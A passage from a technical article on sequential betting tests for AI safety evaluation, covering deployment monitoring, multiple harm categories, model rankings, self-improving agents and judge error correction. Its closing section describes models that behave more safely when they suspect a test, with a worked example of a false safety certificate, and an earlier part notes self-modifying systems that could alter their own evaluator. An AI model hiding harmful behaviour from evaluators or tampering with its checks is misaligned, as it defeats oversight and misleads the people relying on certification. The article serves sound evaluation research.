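When nobody can state a limit for normal behaviour, a monitor can use conformal test martingales, which Ramdas and colleagues discuss. These test whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The monitor calculates how unusual each new response is and ranks it among all responses so far. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, the new response is equally likely to have any rank.

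The monitor can then bet that new responses will be unusual. It might, for example, multiply wealth by 2.8 when a response falls in the most unusual tenth and by 0.8 otherwise, which averages 1 under the null. If 40% of responses start to fall in that tenth, wealth reaches 20 after about 11 responses. Wealth can grow in a single game here because the monitor sees only the ranks, not the full data. If the alarm doesn't come soon, the signal fades as the new responses accumulate in the comparison group.

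To run such a monitor indefinitely, a developer can again start new bets as time passes. An alarm may have a harmless cause, such as students asking different questions during exam season. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) presents a method that learns which interpretable features of the text have changed, to make alarms easier to understand.

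### Dependence in deployed use

Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption for a deployed chatbot. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that users adapt to earlier answers, search sources change, tools feed results back into the conversation, and developers update the model. Xie therefore treats deployed use as one long dependent process and suggests monitoring a score for each interaction, such as whether the answer was safe. An alarm could lead to recalibration, human review or suspending a feature. The article outlines a research programme and contains no experiments.

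E-detectors can handle dependence between responses because their null hypothesis can be stated for each response conditional on the earlier ones. But that null may be too strict for chat. A user halfway through a successful jailbreak might have a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer on the next turn, even if only one conversation in 10,000 is like this. Betting on every turn of that conversation could raise an alarm even though the service as a whole meets its limit.

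Long conversations also make it hard to define normal behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested change detectors with thresholds calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate. In replayed sessions, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of the changes. In a second study, performance declined from the first turn even in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour, so the detectors had no period of stable performance to learn from.

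For a claim about the whole service, a safety team can avoid much of this by sampling complete conversations at random from each day's traffic and scoring each one once. The chance that a sampled conversation is harmful then equals that day's harm rate, however strongly its turns depend on one another. This monitor will react more slowly than one that checks every turn, but it will test the rate the team set out to limit.

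## Testing many harm categories, models and versions at once

An e-process controls the false-alarm rate for one null hypothesis, however often the evaluator checks it, but it does not correct for testing several hypotheses. Suppose a safety team monitors ten harm categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and tests each against its own limit at α = 5%. If the model meets all ten limits and the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

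Statisticians control one of two error rates when testing many hypotheses at once. The familywise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. Familywise control suits findings that a team will publish or act on individually. False-discovery control suits a list of categories to investigate further, where one wrong entry in twenty wastes little work.

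A common release rule, which requires a model to pass a test in every harm category, needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose each test must show, at the 5% level, that the model's harm rate is below 1%. A model that exceeds the limit in some category can be released only if the test for that category makes an error, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good models often fail under this rule. If each test passes a good model 90% of the time and the tests are independent, a model that is good in all ten categories passes every test only 35% of the time.

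### How to combine e-values

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of tests. With ten categories, the team rejects a null hypothesis when wealth reaches 200 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, the number of prompts needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. With the earlier bet on a harm rate of 5% against a limit of 1%, a category whose true rate is 5% typically reaches 20 after 73 prompts and 200 after 128. With 1,000 categories, it would take about 240 prompts to reach the threshold.

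A team may also want a single test of whether the model meets all ten limits. The average of the ten e-values is an e-value for that claim, however strongly the categories depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) cites a proof that weighted averages are the only admissible way to merge e-values whose dependence is unknown. One category with an e-value of 200 is enough to bring the average to 20, but the average does not show which category is responsible.

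Multiplying e-values gives stronger evidence, but it requires independent data or bets made in sequence, as when a second team continues a campaign with new prompts. Categories scored on the same outputs don't qualify. In the extreme case, two categories overlap so much that the judge always gives them the same verdict. At a true harm rate of 1%, the product of the two bets has an average multiplier of

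0.01 × 5² + 0.99 × 0.9596² = 1.16.

After 20 prompts, the product has an expected value of about 20, although the model meets both limits.

### The e-BH procedure on ten categories

Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced the e-BH procedure in 2022 to control the false discovery rate with e-values. It adapts a procedure for p-values that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The team sorts its K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

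K / (kα).

The e-BH procedure rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of those e-values is at least the total number of hypotheses divided by αk. With ten categories and α = 5%, a single rejection needs an e-value of at least 200, two rejections need at least 100 each, and three need at least about 67 each.

| Category | E-value | Threshold at this position |
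|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 150 | 200 |
| Self-harm | 120 | 100 |
| Weapons | 70 | 67 |
| Harassment | 30 | 50 |
| Privacy | 8 | 40 |
| Five others | 3.9 in total | 33 down to 20 |

The third e-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the team rejects the nulls for fraud, self-harm and weapons. The null for fraud is rejected even though its e-value is below 200, because the threshold is lower when the other two are rejected with it. Bonferroni would reject none of the nulls, and testing each category separately at 5% would reject these three plus harassment.

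If the list has R entries, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so its share of the list, 1/R, is at most α/K times its e-value. The false share of the list is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for categories that actually meet their limits. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α times the proportion of true nulls. If α is 5% and seven of the ten categories meet their limits, the false discovery rate is at most 3.5%. Dependence between categories doesn't matter because the proof only adds expected values.

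Familywise control can also improve on Bonferroni. Direct e-Holm, a method by Will Hartog and Lihua Lei, rejects a category if averaging its e-value with those of any group of other categories always gives at least 20. Fraud's lowest average is 23, when it is combined with the six categories whose e-values are below 20, so it passes. Self-harm, at 19, just misses.

### Stopping categories at different times

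The team can stop testing each category at a different time and keep its e-value from that point, even if the stopping rule looks at all ten categories. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that e-BH still works, provided every e-process remains valid when the stopping rule uses information from all the categories. But the team can't go back and use each category's highest past e-value.

With two categories at α = 5%, rejecting one null hypothesis requires an e-value of at least 40, and rejecting both requires e-values of at least 20 each. Suppose the e-values are 30 for privacy and 10 for fraud after 100 prompts, then 12 for privacy and 30 for fraud after 200. The team can't reject either hypothesis at either time, but it could have rejected both at prompt 200 if it had stopped testing privacy at prompt 100 and kept that e-value of 30.

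Tavyrikov and colleagues argue that nobody should have to regret collecting more data, so procedures should use the highest value each e-process has reached. They also show that e-BH no longer guarantees control of the false discovery rate when it uses these highest values. In their example with two true nulls, the rate is about 5.4%, above the 5% limit. Familywise error control based on averages also fails in this example.

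The remedy is to shrink a category's highest wealth M with a function called an adjuster, such as √M − 1. A peak of 441 then counts as 20, and a category needs a peak of almost 4,600 to count as 67. Bonferroni doesn't need an adjuster. Once a category's wealth reaches 200, the team can reject its null permanently, because Ville's inequality covers each category's whole history.

The order in which the judge scores outputs can cause a subtler problem. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give an example with two streams of coin tosses, where the second stream reveals each toss in the first stream one round early. A gambler bets half their wealth on heads in the first stream. They play a second round only if the second stream shows that the next toss will be heads. Although the coin is fair, the gambler leaves with an average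 of $1.25 for each dollar they started with.

A similar problem could arise if a judge scores a batch of outputs for weapons on Monday and the same batch for violence on Tuesday. Monday's verdicts help predict Tuesday's, so a team that uses them to decide when to stop the violence test may no longer have a valid e-value. In the worst case, the false discovery rate across ten categories could be 2.9 times its limit. The team can avoid this by drawing prompts independently and scoring each output for every category before moving to the next output.

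### Ranking several models

Ranking ten models involves 45 pairs and 90 possible claims of the form "A is safer than B". Leaderboards also grow, and Kotawala points out that each new model can add a comparison with every model already listed. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, five of nine comparisons between adjacently ranked models remained unresolved under continuous monitoring, even though each involved only one pair.

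Three methods from 2026 offer anytime-valid rankings with familywise control. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) presents SERPANT, which ranks models by people's preferences between two answers. It runs an e-process for each claim and uses earlier results to choose the next pair of models, so that annotators spend their time on close comparisons. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of claims, so with ten models each claim needs a wealth of 1,800.

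In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) rank models that all answer the same questions. Their method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. Each ordering implies that certain claims are false, and the method discards it when the average wealth from betting on those claims reaches 20. It reports only conclusions that hold in every remaining ordering. An easy question helps every model at once, so the e-values depend on one another and the method must average them.

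Testing whole orderings of models can use indirect evidence. Suppose there are three models, and wealth is 40 for each of the claims "B is safer than A", "B is safer than C" and "C is safer than A", and close to zero for the reverse claims. Of the 13 possible orderings, eight rank A as at least as safe as B. The evidence is just enough to reject all eight, so the method certifies that B is safer than A, although it can't yet rank C. Bonferroni uses only the direct comparison between B and A, and would need a wealth of 120 on it.

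Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test, while theirs were wrong at least once in 1.6%. They also replayed the results of 395 language models from a public leaderboard. Halfway through the knowledge benchmark MMLU, their method had certified 86% of the true differences among all 395 models, but only 50% of those among the top twenty. Halfway through the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, it had certified none among the top twenty.

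The evaluator can also stop testing a model once there is enough evidence to decide about it. Identifying the top three of the 395 models took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models could be ruled out early. Each retired model keeps the wealth it has when testing stops, even if its wealth was higher earlier. The method requires a fixed list of models and a random order of questions, so it does not cover models added later or prompts chosen adaptively.

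The third method, BB-EDGE, deals with models whose answers vary from run to run. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs ten models through the same benchmark repeatedly and ranks them by their expected scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 runs in nine cases.

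Tests that bet on one question at a time can mislead when the set of questions is fixed. If model A is better on the first half of the list and model B on the second, the e-value for "A is better" can grow very large by the halfway point even though the models' averages over the full list are equal. BB-EDGE therefore updates its e-values only after a complete run. It groups related questions, such as the turns of one conversation, into blocks and bets on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. It then applies direct e-Holm to all 90 claims.

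BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K after two runs, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. Gao and colleagues also adapted SERPANT to fixed benchmarks and found that it produced too many false claims when models had different strengths or when answers within a conversation were dependent. This is a fair reason not to use SERPANT on fixed benchmarks, but it was built for a stream of independent preferences.

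BB-EDGE assumes that runs are independent. Using different random seeds doesn't guarantee this if the runs share a cache. BB-EDGE also assumes that blocks within a run are independent. An evaluator who doubts the second assumption can treat the whole run as one block, but that is much slower. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, BB-EDGE identified the top four models after four runs, while the one-block version had not done so after 20.

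Rank Confidence Sequences are the natural choice for ranking a fixed list of models by safety on randomly ordered prompts. BB-EDGE suits agent tests that developers have the resources to repeat in full, provided the claim is only about those tests. SERPANT is less suitable because preferences don't measure harm. People can prefer one of two dangerous answers, so a model can win most comparisons and still have a high harm rate.

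None of the reported experiments ranked models by harm rate, and rare harms will make such rankings slow. Suppose two models disagree on 1% of prompts and the safer one wins 75% of those disagreements. With a stake of one half, a single comparison needs about 23 discordant pairs. The Bonferroni threshold for ten models raises that to about 57 pairs, or about 5,700 prompts. Rank Confidence Sequences may need fewer prompts if other models provide indirect evidence.

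### One error budget for all future releases

A developer who tests every update at 5% faces the same problem over time. The developer doesn't know how many updates there will be, so an equal split of the error budget is impossible. Instead, the k-th test can use

α_k = α / [k(k + 1)].

These shares add up to α over an endless series. The last column below shows roughly how much more data each test needs than a single test at 5%, assuming wealth grows at the same rate.

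| Test number | Share of the 5% budget used, as an error rate | Wealth needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 4.1 times |

Balachandran proves a result of this kind for DISCERN, which saves labels by focusing on disagreements. If the error budgets of all the audits add up to 5% and each audit uses fresh traffic, the chance that any of them ever gives a false verdict is at most 5%. This holds even if the developer chooses each update after seeing all earlier results. The same approach works for separate groups of users or document types within one audit, so a developer could find that an update is safe overall but worse for one language.

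Safety can decline even when every verdict is correct, because each audit certifies only that the new version is worse than the previous one by less than a tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 updates that each raise the harm rate by 0.9 points could all pass correctly and raise it by 18 points in total. This gradual decline is called bio-creep. Balachandran's budget guards against single steps that exceed the tolerance, but it doesn't limit the total. To do that, the developer can also compare each update with a fixed reference version.

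*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a lifetime budget to AI systems that modify themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares of the budget, and the system must not be able to alter its evaluator or the record of how much budget it has used.

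A lifetime budget is easier to work within when new test data are easy to obtain. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that test whether two drug products are equivalent or whether a new shopping feature works. A language model proposed ten successive updates to each agent, and the researchers checked each update on newly simulated data. Without these checks, the agents' false-alarm rates rose to 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With a lifetime budget of 0.5% for deploying a faulty version, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%. The agents kept 82% and 96% of the power they would have had with the best valid updates.

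The guarantees are weaker when an agent also generates its own data and evaluations. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a coding agent that issues a certificate for each change, recording the decision and how much of a fixed error budget it used. Sengupta leaves it as an open conjecture that the underlying guarantees hold in this setting. The live coding experiments also omitted the test for edits to the agent's prompts and tools because it took too long, so they provide little evidence of how well that test works.

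### Whether control per decision is enough

ZayxShawn argues against correcting for multiple testing across edits. PACE, the paired betting test for self-improving agents, applies its 5% limit to each edit separately. ZayxShawn tried a method that controls the false discovery rate over a series of edits and found it too cautious. With α at 1%, that method missed the one real improvement. With only 20 test problems, it gained 41 percentage points instead of about 57. PACE found the full improvement in both settings.

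This shows that stricter control can have drawbacks, but the evidence comes from three random seeds and one particular correction. Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. A lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. In one setting, it also reduced useful updates from 5.4 to 5.0 per run and used 20% more data. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were changes with no effect, so it avoided very little harm.

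The stricter levels allotted to later tests reduce power most for small improvements. For one modest gain, the test in these simulations had 29% power at α = 5%, but under 5% power at the level allotted to the tenth test. The researchers calculate that no test limited to 512 observations could exceed 15% power at that level. When test data are limited, approval eventually becomes impossible. With PACE's stake of one half and 40 test problems, wealth can't exceed 1.5^40, or about 11 million, so under the schedule in the table, no edit after the 743rd could pass, even if it won on every problem.

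The right choice depends on the consequences of a false acceptance. An agent that tries hundreds of reversible prompt edits can reasonably control the error rate per decision, since a useless edit mostly just wastes some computation. A public release can expose millions of people to a worse model, and there are far fewer releases than edits. A developer can therefore let the agent test each edit at the 5% level and use the lifetime budget only for versions the agent proposes to release. Each release test needs prompts that the agent hasn't already used.

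## Judge errors, dependent prompts and rules changed midway

An error budget limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, but the test only sees a judge's verdicts. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The recorded rate is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5%.

A bet on 1.5% against the null hypothesis "at most 1%" will typically reach $20 after about 2,800 prompts, even though the model's harm rate is only half the allowed rate. The betting is sound, but the share of flagged outputs is above 1%, so more data will only make the wrong conclusion about harm look more certain.

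Missed harms have the opposite effect. If a judge flags no harmless outputs but catches only 60% of the harmful ones, a model with a harm rate of 1.5% has a recorded rate of 0.9%. A test can then certify the model's harm rate as below 1%.

Some red-teaming tools have much worse judges. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe default scorers that look for phrases such as an affirmative opening. They estimate that such a scorer catches about 90% of successful attacks but also flags about 30% of failed ones. If 5% of attacks really succeed, the scorer reports a success rate of 33%, and only about 14% of the jailbreaks it reports are real. Under their assumptions, a second judge that checks only the flagged outputs raises that share to 57%. This works only if the two judges make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both are the same model with different prompts.

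### Correcting for known error rates

Let S be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and F its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true harm rate into a limit on the recorded rate:

recorded limit = F + (S − F) × true limit.

With S = 90% and F = 1%, a true limit of 1% becomes a recorded limit of 1.89%, so the evaluator bets against 1.89% instead. This correction restores the error rate, but the judge's mistakes still lose information, so detecting a model with a true harm rate of 2% typically takes about 1,600 prompts, compared with 770 with a perfect judge.

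The same equation gives an estimate of the true rate, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (recorded rate − F) / (S − F).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that this adjustment is exact when S and F are known, which they usually are not. Suppose reviewers find 300 harmless outputs, of which the judge flagged three. The 95% interval for F runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the recorded limit in the example could be from 1.1% to 3.8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates on a film dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their authorised limits, reports its corrected rates only as a sensitivity analysis.

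Feng and colleagues also provide a test that allows for uncertainty in S and F, but it needs a fixed sample size, and they found that it has much less power than a test with known error rates.

An evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe can ignore F, because false positives only make the model look worse. If the judge catches at least 80% of harmful outputs, a true harm rate of 1% or more produces a recorded rate of at least 0.8%. A run of 373 unflagged outputs is enough to rule out a harm rate that high, provided the 80% figure is correct. That figure is hard to establish because a safe model produces few harmful outputs to check the judge on. Harmful outputs from an older model could be used instead, but the judge may find them easier to recognise.

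### Random human audits

A more dependable method is to have people review some of the outputs, chosen at random with known probabilities. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general way to combine predictions for every item with a small number of human labels. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extended it to betting. The evaluator calculates the multiplier M from the judge's verdict. If a person also reviews the output, which happens with probability π, the multiplier becomes

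M(judge) + [M(human) − M(judge)] / π.

Take the earlier bet on a harm rate of 5% against a limit of 1%, and suppose reviewers check every flagged output and a random tenth of the rest. Wealth is then multiplied by

- 5 if a reviewer confirms that a flagged output is harmful
- 41.4 if a reviewer finds harm that the judge missed
- 0.96 in all other cases.

A harm the judge misses has a one-in-ten chance of review, so its average multiplier is 0.1 × 41.4 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 5, the same as if people had reviewed everything. The test therefore still applies to the true harm rate, however bad the judge is. If the true rate is 5% and the judge has S = 90% and F = 1%, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 86 outputs and 13 human reviews. Without the judge, people would need to review about 73 outputs.

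The choice of outputs to review matters a lot here. If reviewers checked only a tenth of the flagged outputs too, a single false positive could make wealth negative, so the evaluator would have to place much smaller bets. Even with a perfect judge, the test would then take about 720 outputs and 72 reviews, which saves almost nothing.

The evaluator can update the judge and the review probabilities during the test, using only earlier results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is more likely to send an item to reviewers when its human label is hard to predict. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method.

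The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human reviewers. In one of Arawjo's simulations, tests on the raw verdicts gave false positives about 37% of the time, even though Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, a level conventionally called "almost perfect". Arawjo also warns against improving a judge's prompt on the same outputs later used to measure its errors, because the judge will then look more accurate than it is.

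### Errors that favour one model

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the recorded difference in harm rates is S − F times the true difference, where S is the share of harmful responses the judge flags and F is the share of harmless responses it flags. The smaller difference reduces an A/B test's power, but two equally safe models still have equal recorded rates. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the recorded rates can differ even when the true rates are equal.

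Suppose chatbots A and B fail on the same 2% of prompts, and the judge catches every failure. It also flags 1% of A's harmless answers and 2% of B's, perhaps because B's refusals repeat more of the dangerous request. The judge then flags only B on about 1.9% of prompts and only A on about 1%. With a stake of 0.2, the paired betting test typically declares A safer after about 2,100 prompts.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on benchmark questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

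| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | One correction for both models | Separate human labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In both subjects, the 95% intervals for the raw verdicts and for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so both methods favoured the wrong model. The shared correction increased the error because it divides by an estimate of S − F, which magnifies any mismatch between the models. Separate labels gave a reasonable estimate in mathematics. In biology they favoured the right model but exaggerated its lead, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

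Hiding the models' names from the judge does not solve this. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps will therefore look worse, even if the judge treats every agent alike. In a simulation with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them, based on the judge's exact average error rates, never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random human audits of each agent nearly eliminated the bias.

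### Prompts that fail together

An e-process doesn't need independent prompts, but each prompt's chance of harm, given all earlier results, has to stay within the limit. Near-duplicates break this condition. Suppose an evaluator writes 32 templates and makes ten prompts from each, and all ten always get the same verdict. If 1% of possible templates produce harm, the average harm rate is exactly 1%. But once one prompt from a template has produced a harmful output, the chance of harm for the template's remaining prompts is 100%.

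With the bet on 5%, a single harmful template multiplies wealth by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis wherever the template appears in the list. The chance that at least one of the 32 templates is harmful is about 27%, so the false-alarm rate is more than five times the intended 5%.

Shuffling the 320 prompts does not help. If one template is harmful, the shuffled list still contains ten harmful outputs, and wealth still ends at about 27. Wang (2026) makes the same point in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a benchmark of how models read stock charts, and recommends betting on whole episodes or blocks.

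In this example, the evaluator can calculate the share X of harmful outputs for each template and multiply wealth once per template by

1 + 4.04 × (X − 0.01).

A template whose prompts are all judged harmful now multiplies wealth by 5, as a single harmful prompt did before. The evaluator has 32 observations instead of 320, but the extra prompts can still help. If prompts from the same template often get different verdicts, X varies less and the evaluator can bet more. When templates have different numbers of prompts, drawing them in proportion to their size ensures that the result still applies to the average prompt.

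Ameur and colleagues measured the effect of such groups on an ordinary fixed-sample comparison. They simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of runs, while grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

If the evaluator scores each conversation once, as in the earlier monitoring example, and calls it harmful when any turn is harmful, the limit needs to be restated per conversation. A 1% chance of harm per turn allows almost a 10% chance per ten-turn conversation. The evaluator can also group retries of an attack by goal, as in the earlier test of whole attack campaigns, and average repeated answers to one prompt into one score.

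Drawing prompts without replacement from a small pool causes a different kind of dependence. If ten prompts in a pool of 1,000 produce harm and the first 900 outputs are all harmless, ten of the remaining 100 prompts are harmful. An evaluator who starts betting then at the odds for a 1% rate has an unfair advantage. Recalculating the odds before every draw, based on how many harmful prompts could remain under the null hypothesis, removes that advantage.

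### What an evaluator may change during a test

The evaluator can stop early, continue past the planned end or change the size of future bets without breaking the guarantee. They can also change which prompts come next, as in adaptive red-teaming, if the null hypothesis covers all of them. Other changes break the guarantee.

| Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing a bet after seeing its outcome | The odds are no longer fair |
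| Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 because wealth has stalled at 12 | The false-alarm rate is 10%, not 5% |
| Trying several limits on the harm rate and reporting the one the test rejects | Each limit adds another chance of a false alarm |
| Removing prompts that seem unfair after the model has failed on them | The results decide which prompts count |
| Restarting a losing test and reporting only the winner | Five attempts can give a false-alarm rate of 23% |

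A confidence sequence does let the evaluator choose the limit afterwards, because it covers every possible rate at once.

The evaluator can also restart if they budget for it. For up to five attempts, they can give each one 20 cents of the starting dollar. If four attempts lose everything and the fifth multiplies its stake by 20, the evaluator has $4, which is not enough to reject.

Software may drop failed runs automatically, which can make the omission hard to notice. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming tools often record an attempt as "attack failed" when the scorer could not evaluate it, for instance because a filter blocked the response or the call ended in an error. They expect this to happen more often when the attack was working. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed and the scorer cannot evaluate 20 of those, the reported success rate is 3% instead of 5%. They recommend reporting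 such attempts as a separate outcome. In a betting test, the cautious choice is to count them as harmful when trying to show that the model is safe, and as harmless when trying to show that it is unsafe.

Testers can replace the judge or its instructions for future outputs, but doing so changes what a rejection means. A rejection then indicates that the recorded rate exceeded the limit under at least one version, but not which one. Rescoring old outputs because the new judge gives better results breaks the guarantee.

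When the judge is another company's model, it can change without the evaluator's knowledge. *Who Drifted* describes a method that regularly sends the judge a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. A second betting test monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect these fixed outputs, so an alarm from the second test points to the judge. In one experiment, the method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter judge prompt also distorted the main monitor, and the method correctly attributed that change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

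### A record that others can check

An outsider can verify a betting test by recalculating the wealth and confirming that every bet came before its outcome. For this, the evaluator needs to write down the following before the first output:

- the null hypothesis, the false-alarm rate and what counts as one observation
- the pool of prompts, the method of drawing them and any groups of related prompts
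- the exact versions, instructions and settings of the model and the judge
- the betting rule, preferably as code
- the treatment of errors, refusals to score and missing verdicts.

During the test, the evaluator logs every output in order, with its verdict, the bet and the resulting wealth. For audited outputs, the log also needs the review probability and the human label. It should include abandoned tests and the date of every rule change. A timestamped copy of the plan, held by someone outside the team, makes it hard to rewrite the rules later.

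*CELEUS* requires the evaluator to fix the model before drawing the pool and to fix the surrogate's predictions before the evaluation starts.

### Behaviour under test and in use

Even with a complete record and a perfect judge, the test supports claims only about the sampled prompts and how the model behaved while answering them. Users may ask different questions, hold longer conversations or give the model tools it did not have during the test.

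The model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Models sometimes voice this suspicion during safety evaluations.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it would behave worse in real use, but the effect on a test could be large. A model might cause harm in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, its harm rate under test is 0.08%, and it has a 79% chance of producing 299 clean outputs in a row and being certified as "below 1%". That certificate would be correct for the test, but the harm rate would be 2% in a deployment where the model takes every conversation to be real. Adding prompts would only narrow the interval around 0.08%.

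An evaluator can look for this effect with the paired betting test. Each request appears in two versions, one that looks like an evaluation and one that resembles ordinary use. The null hypothesis is that the realistic version is no more likely to produce harm than the other. Failing to reject it is much less informative than rejecting it, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.
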